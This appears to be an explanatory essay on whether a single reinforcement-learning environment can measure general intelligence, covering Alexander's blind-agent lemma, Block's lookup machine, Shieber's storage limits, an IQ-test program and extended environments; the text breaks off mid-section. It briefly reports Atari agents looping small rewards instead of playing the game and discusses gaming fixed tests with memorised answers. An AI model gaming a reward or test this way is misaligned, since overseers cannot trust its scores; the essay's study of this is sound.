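# Why no single environment can test general intelligence

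## What are agents, environments and total reward?

Research on measuring machine intelligence tries to determine how able a program is in general, rather than at one task such as chess or translation. Researchers have proposed many tests since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that human judges converse with a machine by teletype and try to tell it from a person. Much of the mathematical work uses a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The model consists of an agent and an environment, and it reduces a test to one number, the total reward the agent collects. This makes it a mathematical question whether a single well-designed environment could measure general intelligence on its own.

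### Agents and environments

A video game is a simple example of the model. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that lets a program play the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each step the program receives one screen of the game, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine positions of the stick, with or without the button). It then receives a new screen and a reward, which is typically the change in the score since the last screen. The program is the agent and the screen is its observation. Everything else is the environment, including the game's code, the console and the rule that turns points into rewards.

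The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write it as o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ …, with the environment going first so that the agent has something to respond to. Histories get long quickly. In the Atari experiments, the agents chose an action every fifth frame and an episode could run for 18,000 frames, so the history of a full episode contained 3,600 actions, plus the observations and rewards between them.

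Formally, an agent is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action. Legg and Hutter put no limit on how the rule works inside, and their examples include an algorithm that generates the digits of √e and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. An agent can learn while following a single rule, because the rule can give different answers as the history grows. For example, an agent that plays badly for a thousand steps and well afterwards is still following one rule. But an agent cannot carry lessons from one environment into the next. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, contrasts this with chess ratings, which treat a player as someone who gets better or worse from game to game.

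An environment is also a rule. In a deterministic environment, the same actions always produce the same observations and rewards, so Alexander can write it as a function, e(a₁, …, aₙ) = (r, o), which takes the actions so far and returns the next reward and observation. The function doesn't need earlier observations and rewards as inputs because the actions determine them. For example, in a video game with no randomness, pressing the same buttons at the same moments always produces the same game.

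A stochastic environment involves chance. In the Two Coins Game, an example from Legg and Hutter, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. The same guess can win in one round and lose in the next, so the environment's rule gives probabilities. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time, and guesses of 0 and 2 each win a quarter of the time. Agents may also choose at random. Legg and Hutter allow chance in both agents and environments, while Alexander's 2019 paper excludes it from both.

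The best strategy in the fair-coin game is to guess 1 every time. An agent that does this is blind, meaning that its actions depend only on the number of the step, never on its observations or rewards. Alexander's simplest example outputs 0 forever. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar agent, which holds one joystick action for a whole episode, as a baseline for their learning programs. A blind agent can also follow a script of a million different moves. The script may be excellent, but the agent cannot depart from it when something unexpected happens, which is why it is also called an open-loop policy. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study agents that meet a weaker condition. These reward-ignoring agents, which include all blind agents, ignore rewards but may still respond to observations.

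### Why the total must stay finite

An agent's total reward in an environment is the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … of the rewards it receives there. If the rewards depend on chance, we use the expected total instead, which is the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities.

Legg and Hutter describe a small deterministic game, a playground slide, in which total reward can be calculated by hand. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting on step k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing gives no reward, but on the next step the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding on step k gives 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that always rests gets a total of 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. An agent that climbs on every odd step gets 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, because resting gives some reward immediately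 and climbing gives none.

The rewards on the slide shrink as the game goes on, which keeps both sums finite. Suppose instead that rewards don't shrink. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another spends 80 steps exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to about 900. If the game never ends, both totals are infinite, so total reward can't rank the two agents. Alexander gives a more extreme example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step no matter what the agent does. When rewards can be negative, the total may not exist. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that alternates between rewards of +1 and −1 forever, so every agent's running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles.

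The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps away by γⁱ, for some number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 at a distance of ten steps and about 0.004 at a hundred. Legg and Hutter decided against discounting in their definition because someone has to choose γ, and any choice limits how far ahead an agent will plan. At 0.95 an agent will not plan much beyond 20 steps. Whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. For example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but too few for chess. Legg and Hutter instead require that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1, however long it runs.

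Alexander's condition is looser. He allows negative rewards and requires only that the total converge to a finite number for every possible agent. He says a video game meets this condition if nobody can play it forever, or if its score never falls and has an upper limit. Not every real game ends by itself. Bellemare and colleagues had to limit the length of an episode partly because an agent playing *Tennis* could refuse to serve and so continue indefinitely.

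Legg and Hutter argue that reward is somebody's interpretation of the state of things, not a feature of the universe, so a cap on reward restricts only the scoring. Strictly, reward belongs to a separate goal system, which they include in the environment for convenience. This seems a fair reply to the objection that the world has no such cap, since whoever writes a test also writes its scoring. Alexander compares the endless run of steps to the endless memory tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No real computer has such a tape, but computer scientists still find the model useful.

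A finite total reward can still fail to measure what the designer intended. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a later paper on the same Atari platform, reports that in some games an agent can raise its score by collecting small rewards in an endless loop, without ever attempting what a person would consider the point of the game. This counts as success within the model, where the agent's only goal is reward.

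### The lure of a single test

Legg and Hutter drew their model from psychology. They collected definitions of human intelligence and chose ten that they thought shared a perspective, including those of Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard. These definitions describe a person dealing with an environment and imply a goal that the person can achieve or fail to achieve. They also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the environment never surprised the person. Legg and Hutter condensed these ideas into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Reward supplies the goals. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words but can reward the dog for doing it, and reward also works for a machine that understands no language.

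Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. This is why their definition includes a "wide range" of environments. But a wide range is hard to test. Legg and Hutter took it to mean all computable environments, of which there are infinitely many, and defined universal intelligence as a weighted average over them, which no computer can evaluate exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that this measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A researcher can, however, build and run a single environment and score every agent in it on the same scale.

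Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that playing chess at a high level shows intelligence in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person must have used general abilities to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the skill in some other way. People infer each other's intelligence from single skills like this, which is another reason it is easy to believe that one environment would be enough.

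Chess is a narrow example, and some proposed tests demand much more. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys several, including Mahoney's proposal to score programs by how far they can compress text. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People need about 1, because they also use the logic of the text and their knowledge of the world. A program that closed this gap would have to model much of what people know, although the survey reports the criticism that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI.

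The agent-environment model allows a single environment to contain many tasks. According to Legg and Hutter, seemingly any game, problem or test fits the model, and specifying the environment is enough to specify the test. A designer could therefore imagine one enormous environment that opens with chess, moves on to translation and then to protein folding, changes the rules without warning, and rewards only the agents that keep up. Chollet's argument against chess does not apply to such a test. He holds that skill at a task fails to demonstrate intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task", one that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks, and the enormous environment could be such a task.

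The question is whether there is a fixed environment e that ranks all agents by intelligence through total reward alone, so that for any two agents A and B, A is more intelligent than B exactly when A's total reward in e is larger than B's. Every agent faces the same e, with no adjustments for individual agents. An agent here is any rule that turns histories into actions, including rules that nobody would think of building. The tester uses only the total reward, without looking at how the agent works or what it did to earn that reward.

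Alexander showed in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (*Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2019) that no single deterministic environment can test the general intelligence of deterministic agents. For every agent, there is a blind agent, which ignores everything that happens to it, that collects exactly the same total reward in that environment. Ranking agents by that total would therefore put even the most capable agent level with a blind one.

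## How can an agent that ignores its inputs match a strong one?

The blind agent can match the strong one by copying its actions. Suppose the strong agent plays in the environment once and we record every action it takes. If the blind agent then repeats those actions in order, it earns exactly what the strong agent earned. Alexander proves this as Lemma 2 of his paper, but the result is easy to mistake for a stronger one.

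### The proof

When any deterministic agent A interacts with any deterministic environment e, the environment first gives A a reward r₁ and an observation o₁. A responds with an action a₁, and the environment returns the next reward and observation, e(a₁) = (r₂, o₂). A then chooses a₂ based on the whole history so far, the environment returns e(a₁, a₂) = (r₃, o₃), and the interaction continues this way. A's actions form a list, a₁, a₂, a₃, …, which is endless if the interaction is.

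Now define B as the agent that plays aᵢ at step i, whatever it observes and whatever it earns. B is therefore blind.

When B plays in e, it gets the same first reward and observation as A did, because e gives them before any action. B then plays a₁, as A did. The environment's rule takes only actions as input, so it returns the same r₂ and o₂. The same holds at every later step, because B reads A's next action off the list and e, having received the same actions, returns the same reward and observation. A and B therefore earn the same total reward.

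The proof relies on determinism to ensure that the same actions bring the same rewards. It makes no assumptions about how A works or how well A plays, so B would match a strong A or a weak one.

Lemma 2 has the form "for every e and every A there is a B". B comes last, so it can be built for one particular environment and agent, and its list may be useless in a different environment. Alexander doesn't claim that one blind agent matches all agents, or that any blind agent does well in every environment.

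Alexander states the lemma only for deterministic agents, but it extends to agents that make some of their choices by chance. If A tosses coins as it plays, B can toss all of A's coins before the game begins. Once the results are fixed, A is a deterministic agent, and the proof supplies a list of the actions it would take in e, which B then plays. B plays each possible list with the same probability as A would, so the two agents have the same expected total reward. B's actions depend on the coins and the step number, but not on anything that happens in the environment. A blind agent without coins may be unable to match A's expected total exactly, but some fixed list always does at least as well, because an average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it.

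### A maze with five lights

A maze with five junctions in a row shows how well the copy does and how easily it fails. Each junction has a light, which is green when left is the correct turn and red when right is. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0, and either way the path leads to the next junction. In one such maze, the lights are always green, red, red, green, red.

One agent, the reader, follows the lights, turns left, right, right, left, right, and scores 5. A blind agent, the replayer, makes the same turns from a fixed list and also scores 5.

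The lemma also applies to agents that learn. Imagine an agent that knows each colour stands for a different turn but not which is which. It turns right at the first junction, earns nothing, concludes that green must mean left, and makes no more mistakes, scoring 4. The blind agent that matches it plays R, R, R, L, R, also failing at the first junction and succeeding at the other four. Its early error followed by steady success looks like learning, although it has learned nothing.

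The reader and the replayer score differently when the lights change. In a maze with the lights red, green, red, red, green, the reader scores 5 again. The replayer still turns left, right, right, left, right. Only the third turn is correct, so it scores 1.

Five lights with two colours each make 32 possible mazes. The reader scores 5 in all of them. The replayer scores 5 in only one and averages 2.5 across all 32. No other list would average more, because each light is green in 16 of the mazes and red in the other 16, so any fixed turn is correct half the time. The replayer would also average 2.5 in a single maze that picked its lights at random on each run. In the one fixed maze, however, both agents score 5, so total reward does not distinguish them.

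The blind agent B sometimes needs randomness to match an agent that acts randomly. Suppose an agent follows each light with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns the wrong way. Its expected total in the fixed maze is 4.5. No single list of turns can score 4.5, because every list earns a whole number of points. B can match the agent by drawing its list at random beforehand, with a 0.9 chance of writing down the correct turn for each junction.

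### What follows for a single test

If a tester measures intelligence by total reward in e, every agent ties with some blind agent. Alexander assumes that a reasonable measure of intelligence should not have this property. Someone could reject this assumption, but it is modest, since a blind agent neither learns nor adapts. The argument needs only one agent that is more intelligent than every blind agent. That agent would still tie with some blind agent on total reward in e, so total reward in e would not rank agents by intelligence.

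Scoring the same game differently would not distinguish A from B. In the proof, the two agents produce the same observations, actions and rewards in the same order, which is more than the lemma states. A tester who studied the complete record would therefore be no better able to tell them apart than one who saw only the total reward. Telling the agents apart would require looking inside them or putting them in a different environment.

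The tester could also ban blind agents, but a designer can get around the ban by giving the agent a token response to its input. For example, an agent could play L, R, R, L, R when the first light is green and turn left at every junction when it is red. This agent isn't blind, since its actions depend on the first light. It still scores 5 in the fixed maze, though it is not much more capable than the replayer.

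Lemma 2 shows that a matching blind agent exists, but finding one can be hard. Only one of the 32 possible lists earns a perfect score in the maze, so a list picked by tossing coins has a 1 in 32 chance of being the right one. Real games are much harder to guess. An Atari episode of 3,600 actions, with 18 choices each time, allows about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ lists. Alexander's proof describes one way to get a matching list, which is to let the strong agent play, but this requires already having that agent.

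A high score can still be evidence of ability. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be the reader or a list that someone chose at random. If the agent scores 5, the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of the reader. But if the alternative is a list someone copied from an earlier run, both would score 5, so the odds stay even. The strength of the evidence depends on how the agent could have come by its actions, which the tester can't learn from the score.

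### Whose intelligence does the list show?

One objection is that the replayer scores 5 because something that could read the lights went through the maze first and produced the list, so perhaps the score still measures intelligence indirectly.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a similar case for conversation. It argues against the view that intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, which is the idea behind the Turing Test. Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout, then load them all onto a simple machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge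 replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and does the same again. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine would give sensible replies to anything, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block did not think this reasoning applied to every machine that people build. He argued that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a person's intelligence is no less theirs because their parents worked hard to produce it. His machine has no such mechanisms, and its programmers had to supply every reply separately.

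Block also gave an example without any stored answers. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. He copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. Anyone who discovers this will stop admiring Jones's chess. Block's principle is that a performance misleads us about a system's intelligence to the extent that it echoes the intelligence of another.

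By this principle, the objection is correct about where the list came from, but that counts against the test. The replayer scores 5 because the reader scored 5, so a tester who wants to measure the replayer ends up measuring the reader.

The list of moves doesn't have to come from a strong player. An agent that turns left at every junction of the fixed maze earns 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, for a total of 2. Those rewards show that left was correct at the first and fourth junctions and wrong at the others, so the perfect list must be L, R, R, L, R. Working this out doesn't require looking at the lights. A person has to notice that right is correct wherever left is wrong, but a few lines of code can then apply that rule. Without a practice run in a new maze, that code would do no better there than the replayer. The maze is a favourable case, because a list is harder to recover this way when rewards come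 rarely or long after the actions that earned them.

### Why a table is so much larger than a list

Block's machine reads everything the judge types and has an answer ready for every possible question, whereas Alexander's blind agent ignores its inputs and has answers for only one course of events. In the maze, a table with a response to every sequence of lights an agent could have seen would need 62 entries: 2 for the first junction, 4 for the second, then 8, 16 and 32. An agent with this table would score 5 in all 32 mazes. The replayer's list has five entries and is reliable in only one maze.

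Block needed the full table because the view he was attacking concerns replies to any question. To estimate the table's size, he started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that this size didn't matter because his machine only had to be logically possible. If intelligence just means a capacity for sensible replies, then a machine with that capacity and no intelligence is a counterexample, even if it is imaginary.

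In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that a judge who allows a tiny chance of error and makes modest assumptions about physics can rule the machine out after a very short conversation. He also traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who sketched such a machine in 1956.

Shieber's argument starts with sampling. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a board land on red, red probably covers at least half of the board. In the same way, a judge can ask a random sample of questions and draw conclusions about the rest. Shieber calculates that an agent that can handle fewer than half of all possible questions has about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than three quarters of a random sample of 100, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance with a sample of 1,000. An agent that passes therefore almost certainly has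 answers to a large share of the possible questions, and if it works by memory alone, it must have stored all those answers.

Shieber then estimates how much information the universe could store. He allows one bit for every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across because, on current theory, storing information at a smaller scale would create a black hole. The observable universe then holds at most about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of likely texts doubles with each character. A table of responses would outgrow 10²⁰⁰ bits after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to only about 800 words, still well under five minutes of talk.

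Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened these figures. The original assumptions give a limit of about 37 seconds, but a machine as large as the universe could not fetch its answers in time, because no signal travels faster than light. Counting only the storage that a signal could reach during the test lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, regardless of the size of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than 6 seconds.

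Block suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that his machine could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that modern physics limits the information in a region, however finely its matter can be divided. This seems to rule out building the machine. It doesn't refute Block's claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and Shieber doesn't say that it does.

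None of this is much of a problem for the list. Against a judge who always asks the same questions in the same circumstances, a machine needs only its own half of one conversation. On Block's figures, that is 50 replies of 20 words, or about two typed pages. A complete table, even with just one stored reply to each remark, would have to cover every possible sequence of 50 sentences from the judge, or (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences. The gap between list and table is just as wide for a full-length Atari episode, even if we assume, unrealistically, that only two different screens could appear at each step.

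| Test | One action list | Table covering every history |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with five lights | 5 turns | 62 entries |
| Hour of typed conversation, on Block's figures | 50 replies | about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries |
| Atari episode, two possible screens per step | 3,600 actions | about 10¹⁰⁸⁴ entries |

The Atari list would take up less than two kilobytes. A list grows in proportion to the length of the test, while the table multiplies in size with every step. Shieber himself notes that storing replies to a fixed sample of questions takes space proportional to the length of the questions, and that only covering a large share of all possible questions takes an impossible amount. His argument therefore depends on a judge who picks questions that the machine's builders couldn't foresee. Without such a judge, he describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to a line of conversation the programmers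 have prepared for, and the transcript impresses people who had no part in arranging it. Anyone with prior access to a fixed deterministic environment can prepare in the same way.

The list also avoids a dispute about the table, since some philosophers don't accept that Block's machine shows what he thought it did. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets stricter rules for the thought experiment. For instance, the table must not come from a team of thinking beings who act out a response to every possible input, which would rule out Block's programmers. The paper concludes that the possibility that such a program would be intelligent can't be dismissed out of hand. The replayer is a simpler case. Its behaviour in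 other mazes shows that it isn't intelligent, so even someone who thinks that only behaviour matters can agree.

### Asking for compression as well as a score

If memorising is the problem, one remedy is to limit how much an agent may memorise. *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997) proposed a requirement of this kind. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) reports that under this requirement an agent should both pass the Turing Test and have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain".

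The reasoning comes from a theory of induction, or inferring general rules from particular cases. In this theory, the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest message, where the message states the explanation and then uses it to describe the data. A good explanation shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. Sanghi and Dowe consider induction perhaps the most important part of intelligence, and note that people call Newton, Darwin and Einstein great thinkers mainly because of the theories they inferred. An agent that has found the rule behind its subject can store that rule instead of every case.

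The requirement would exclude Block's table, but its effect on a list depends on the environment. In the maze with five lights, the list L, R, R, L, R takes five bits, so it is shorter than any program that reads the lights and applies a rule to them. Compression therefore favours replaying the list. If the maze has a million lights in no pattern, the list takes a million bits, while the program that reads the lights stays the same length and becomes the shorter of the two.

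A long test is not always enough, because a short program can generate a long list of actions. Suppose that A and e are both short programs. A third program can contain both, simulate A playing in e, and perform the resulting actions in the real environment. This program is only slightly longer than A and e together, even if the game runs for a billion steps. It is compressed, but it is also blind, since it never consults the real environment. The strong agent inside it responds only to a simulated copy of e, so if the real environment differs from that copy, the program will continue with actions that no longer fit. The trick fails with the million random lights only because a program that contains the maze must contain all million of them.

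Dowe and Hajek's demand also changes the kind of test, because the tester can't infer the size of an agent's program from its total reward and has to inspect the program itself. They called the 1998 version of their paper "A non-behavioural, computational extension to the Turing Test", acknowledging with "non-behavioural" that performance alone would not be enough.

### Skill that someone else has paid for

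A program can do well on a familiar test without a list of answers, and it may be enough for the programmer to know what kinds of question to expect. Sanghi and Dowe demonstrated this with IQ tests. They found that the same types of question kept appearing in several published tests, and wrote about 960 lines of Perl to answer some of these types. The program searches each question for keywords. If it finds words such as "next", "number" and "sequence", it checks whether the numbers follow one of a few common patterns, such as a constant difference or the Fibonacci series, and works out the next number. For puzzles that ask for letters to complete two words, it tries everything in a word list.

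The program averaged 96.27 on twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. Its scores on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck ranged from 95 to 112.5. It scored 59 and 60 on two others, and Sanghi and Dowe report that it did badly where a test relied on general knowledge and language.

These scores somewhat overstate what the program could do on its own. People rewrote most of the questions into a form it could accept. When they couldn't present a question to it at all, as with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options. The program also had no method for several common types of question, including number grids, directions and odd-one-out. The experiment shows that a program clearly lacking average human intelligence can get a near-average score with this help, but not that 960 lines of code could sit an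 IQ test unaided. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012) describes it as an elementary program, far smaller than the chess computer Deep Blue.

Sanghi and Dowe blame the way people give IQ tests. The examiner works through a list of questions with known answers and ignores the candidate's earlier answers, while the judge in a Turing Test can follow up on any reply. Alexander quotes part of this diagnosis directly after his proof, but his lemma also covers environments that respond to everything the agent does. A fixed list of answers still works there. A flexible judge makes a good list harder to write by hand, but no harder to copy from a strong agent, because a deterministic judge asks the same follow-up question whenever it gets the same answer.

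Another precaution is to write the questions after the program is finished. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo describe a 2011 challenge in which Detterman promised that he, the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and other researchers would develop a unique set of intelligence tests for a computer. A list copied from older tests would be useless on the new ones. But a program built around the usual types of question might still do well if the new tests resembled the old ones, so the new tests would also need different types of question.

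Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes the general point that a developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building in prior knowledge of the solution or by letting the program practise until it has seen nearly everything the task contains. The score then reflects how much knowledge and data the developer supplied, and may reveal little about the program's ability to handle something new. In the maze with five lights, five bits of prior knowledge or one practice run is enough for a perfect score. Sanghi and Dowe's program got its score mostly from prior knowledge, which they gained by spending hours studying IQ tests.

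Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it started with. He also wants the tasks to be new to the developer as well as to the system, because a developer who has seen a task can give the system the answer. The replayer's 5 would earn no credit by this standard, since its maker supplied every turn. The reader's 5 in an unfamiliar maze would earn some credit, though not much if its maker had told it what the colours mean. The learner had to work out the meanings from a wrong turn and scored only 4 in the same maze, but it acquired part of its skill there.

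## Which single environments escape the counterexample?

Alexander's lemma covers only deterministic environments. In an environment with the right kind of randomness, a blind agent can't match a strong one by copying its actions. Copying can also fail in a deterministic environment that simulates the agent to find out how it would have acted in other circumstances. But an agent can be very limited without being blind, so an environment where blind agents fail may still be a poor test of general intelligence.

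### A maze that changes on every run

Suppose a separate coin toss sets each of the five lights to green or red before every run of the maze. The reader still scores 5 every time. Every blind agent has an expected total of 2.5, even one that picks its list at random.

Alexander's proof fails here because new coin tosses change the lights between A's run and B's, so the same turns no longer bring the same rewards.

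A tester can only estimate an expected total, by running the maze repeatedly. A blind agent has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring 5 in a single run, but its chance of four perfect runs in a row is about one in a million.

Computers usually imitate chance with a generator, a calculation that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. If the maze uses the same seed on every run, it shows the same lights every time, so it is deterministic and the lemma applies, however random the lights look. Using only a few seeds is not much better. Suppose one seed gives the lights green, red, red, green, red and the only other seed gives red, green, red, red, green. An agent that has memorised the correct turns for both seeds can tell from the first light which seed is in use, make the matching turns while ignoring the other four lights, and score 5 every time.

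Chance alone is not enough, either. The Two Coins Game is random, yet a blind agent can play it as well as any other, because nothing the player sees before guessing gives a clue to how the coins will land. In the random maze, the lights change from run to run and also show which turn will pay. (Sticky actions, a rule by which a game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the new one, are another way of adding chance.)

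### Agents that pass and can do nothing else

A more general version of the lemma also holds in random environments, and it follows directly from the definitions of agent, environment and total reward. Let A be any agent and e any environment, and call a history possible if it has some chance of occurring when A plays in e. If an agent B acts exactly as A does after every possible history, then A and B have the same expected total reward in e, no matter what B does after the other histories.

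The environment gives its first reward and observation before any action, so each possible opening is equally likely for agents A and B. After any possible opening, B acts as A does, so each continuation is also equally likely for both. The same holds at every later step. B therefore never meets a history that A could not have met, and what B would do after such a history has no effect on its reward.

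If A and e are both deterministic, only one history can occur, so B needs only one action for each step. B is then a list of actions, and the result reduces to Alexander's lemma.

In the random maze, B needs the right answer to each of the 62 sequences of lights that an agent could see. It doesn't have to store all 62 answers, because a two-line rule that turns left on green and right on red is enough. A person who walks the maze perfectly and can also play chess, translate French and repair a bicycle would score 5, the same as the two-line rule, which can do nothing else. If the builder swapped the meanings of the colours, the rule would take the wrong turn at every junction.

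The random maze can even rank agents in the wrong order. The learner from the earlier example, which has to find out what the colours mean, is right half the time at the first junction and always right after that. Its expected total is 4.5, half a point less than that of a rule that can't learn. The designer could fix this by also tossing a coin before each run to decide which colour means left.

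| Expected total in the maze | Replayer | Two-line rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lights | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Random lights | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Random lights and random colour meanings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The learner now comes first, but a slightly longer rule can match it. The rule turns right at the first junction, checks whether that earned a reward, and uses the result to interpret the remaining lights. Each new source of variation makes the shortest successful program a little longer, but the maze still doesn't test how an agent would act in situations that never occur there. Only an environment that could show an agent anything at all would force B to copy A in every situation A could reach. The universal mixture, a single stochastic environment that blends all computable environments according to their weights, can do this.

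### Testing what the agent would have done

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues describe a different way around the lemma in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. An extended environment is a rule that takes the agent itself and the history so far as inputs and returns the next reward and observation. It can run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened and base the reward on the result. Their first example is an obstacle course with no button, in which spikes appear if the player would have stepped on a button had there been one. Rewinding the course and sending the player down a second path would not give the same information, because the player would remember the first path.

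The lemma doesn't apply to extended environments because two agents can take the same actions and still differ in what they would have done in other situations. For example, the maze with fixed lights can be changed so that, at each junction, the environment also runs a copy of the agent on the same history but with the current light switched to the other colour. The environment gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's real turn is correct and the copy turns the other way. The reader still scores 5. A blind agent scores 0 whatever its list, because it turns the same way under either colour. The environment doesn't need randomness to do this. However, the two-line rule still gets full marks.

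Other extended environments favour blind agents. In one of the paper's examples, the environment runs a copy of the agent through the same history with every past reward changed to 0. It gives a reward of 1 if the copy's action matches the agent's real action and −1 if it doesn't, so it rewards agents for ignoring rewards. Alexander and colleagues note that this seems paradoxical, since an agent might learn from its rewards to ignore them. A blind agent already ignores rewards, so it gets 1 at every step.

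In another example, a button appears on 25% of turns. When there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. When there isn't one, the agent's action has no effect. The environment instead shows a button to a copy of the agent, and the agent loses 1 if the copy pushes it and earns 1 if it doesn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5, even though each push brings an immediate reward. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. All four did worse than an agent that never pushes. PPO did best, averaging about −0.24 per turn, while Q-learning, DQN and A2C averaged between −0.45 and −0.50.

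These environments are meant to measure self-reflection, by which Alexander and colleagues mean taking one's own hypothetical behaviour into account when acting. In a further experiment, they tested a modified agent, which they call the original agent's "reality check". It compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If they all match, it acts as the original would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action from then on. In an ordinary environment the actions always match, so the modified agent acts exactly as the original does and earns the same reward.

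The experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Alexander and colleagues combined it with the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, and separately with one that rewards an agent for acting as if its learning rate were half its real value. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes in each combination, with and without the reality check, and repeated everything ten times. They report that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations.

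They consider the check self-reflective, since the agent examines its own past choices. They attribute the improvement to the invented histories, which often contain actions the agent would never have taken. The copy then freezes and repeats one action, so the environment has a very simple pattern of rewarding that action. An agent can therefore score higher in an extended environment because it behaves more simply in imaginary situations, which is hard to call an increase in general intelligence.

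Extended environments also require much more access to the agent than an ordinary test. The tester must be able to create fresh copies of the agent, train them on invented observations and rewards, and see how they act. Copies with the same training must act the same way, which may not happen if, for example, they all write to one shared file. Some tests also take too much computation. One rewards an agent for acting as it would if its history had run backwards, which would apparently require training a new copy from scratch at every step. A person could take these tests only if someone could simulate that person. Alexander and colleagues call their basic examples far too simple to be good practical benchmarks, which is why they combined them with CartPole.

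Using an extended environment to answer the original question raises a deeper problem. Its rule takes the whole agent as an input, so the reward can be any computable function of the agent. If the designer already had a computable measure of intelligence, the environment could give each agent its score as a reward at the first step and nothing afterwards. Total reward would then rank agents correctly, but only because the designer had already solved the problem of measuring their intelligence.

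### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An agent that succeeds on a broader test must know more, and two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind describe what it must know. For the later theorem, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the surroundings the same and varies the goal. It assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The tester gives it a goal instead of a reward, and it chooses actions based on the goal and the history.

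A simple goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, or on the next step. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

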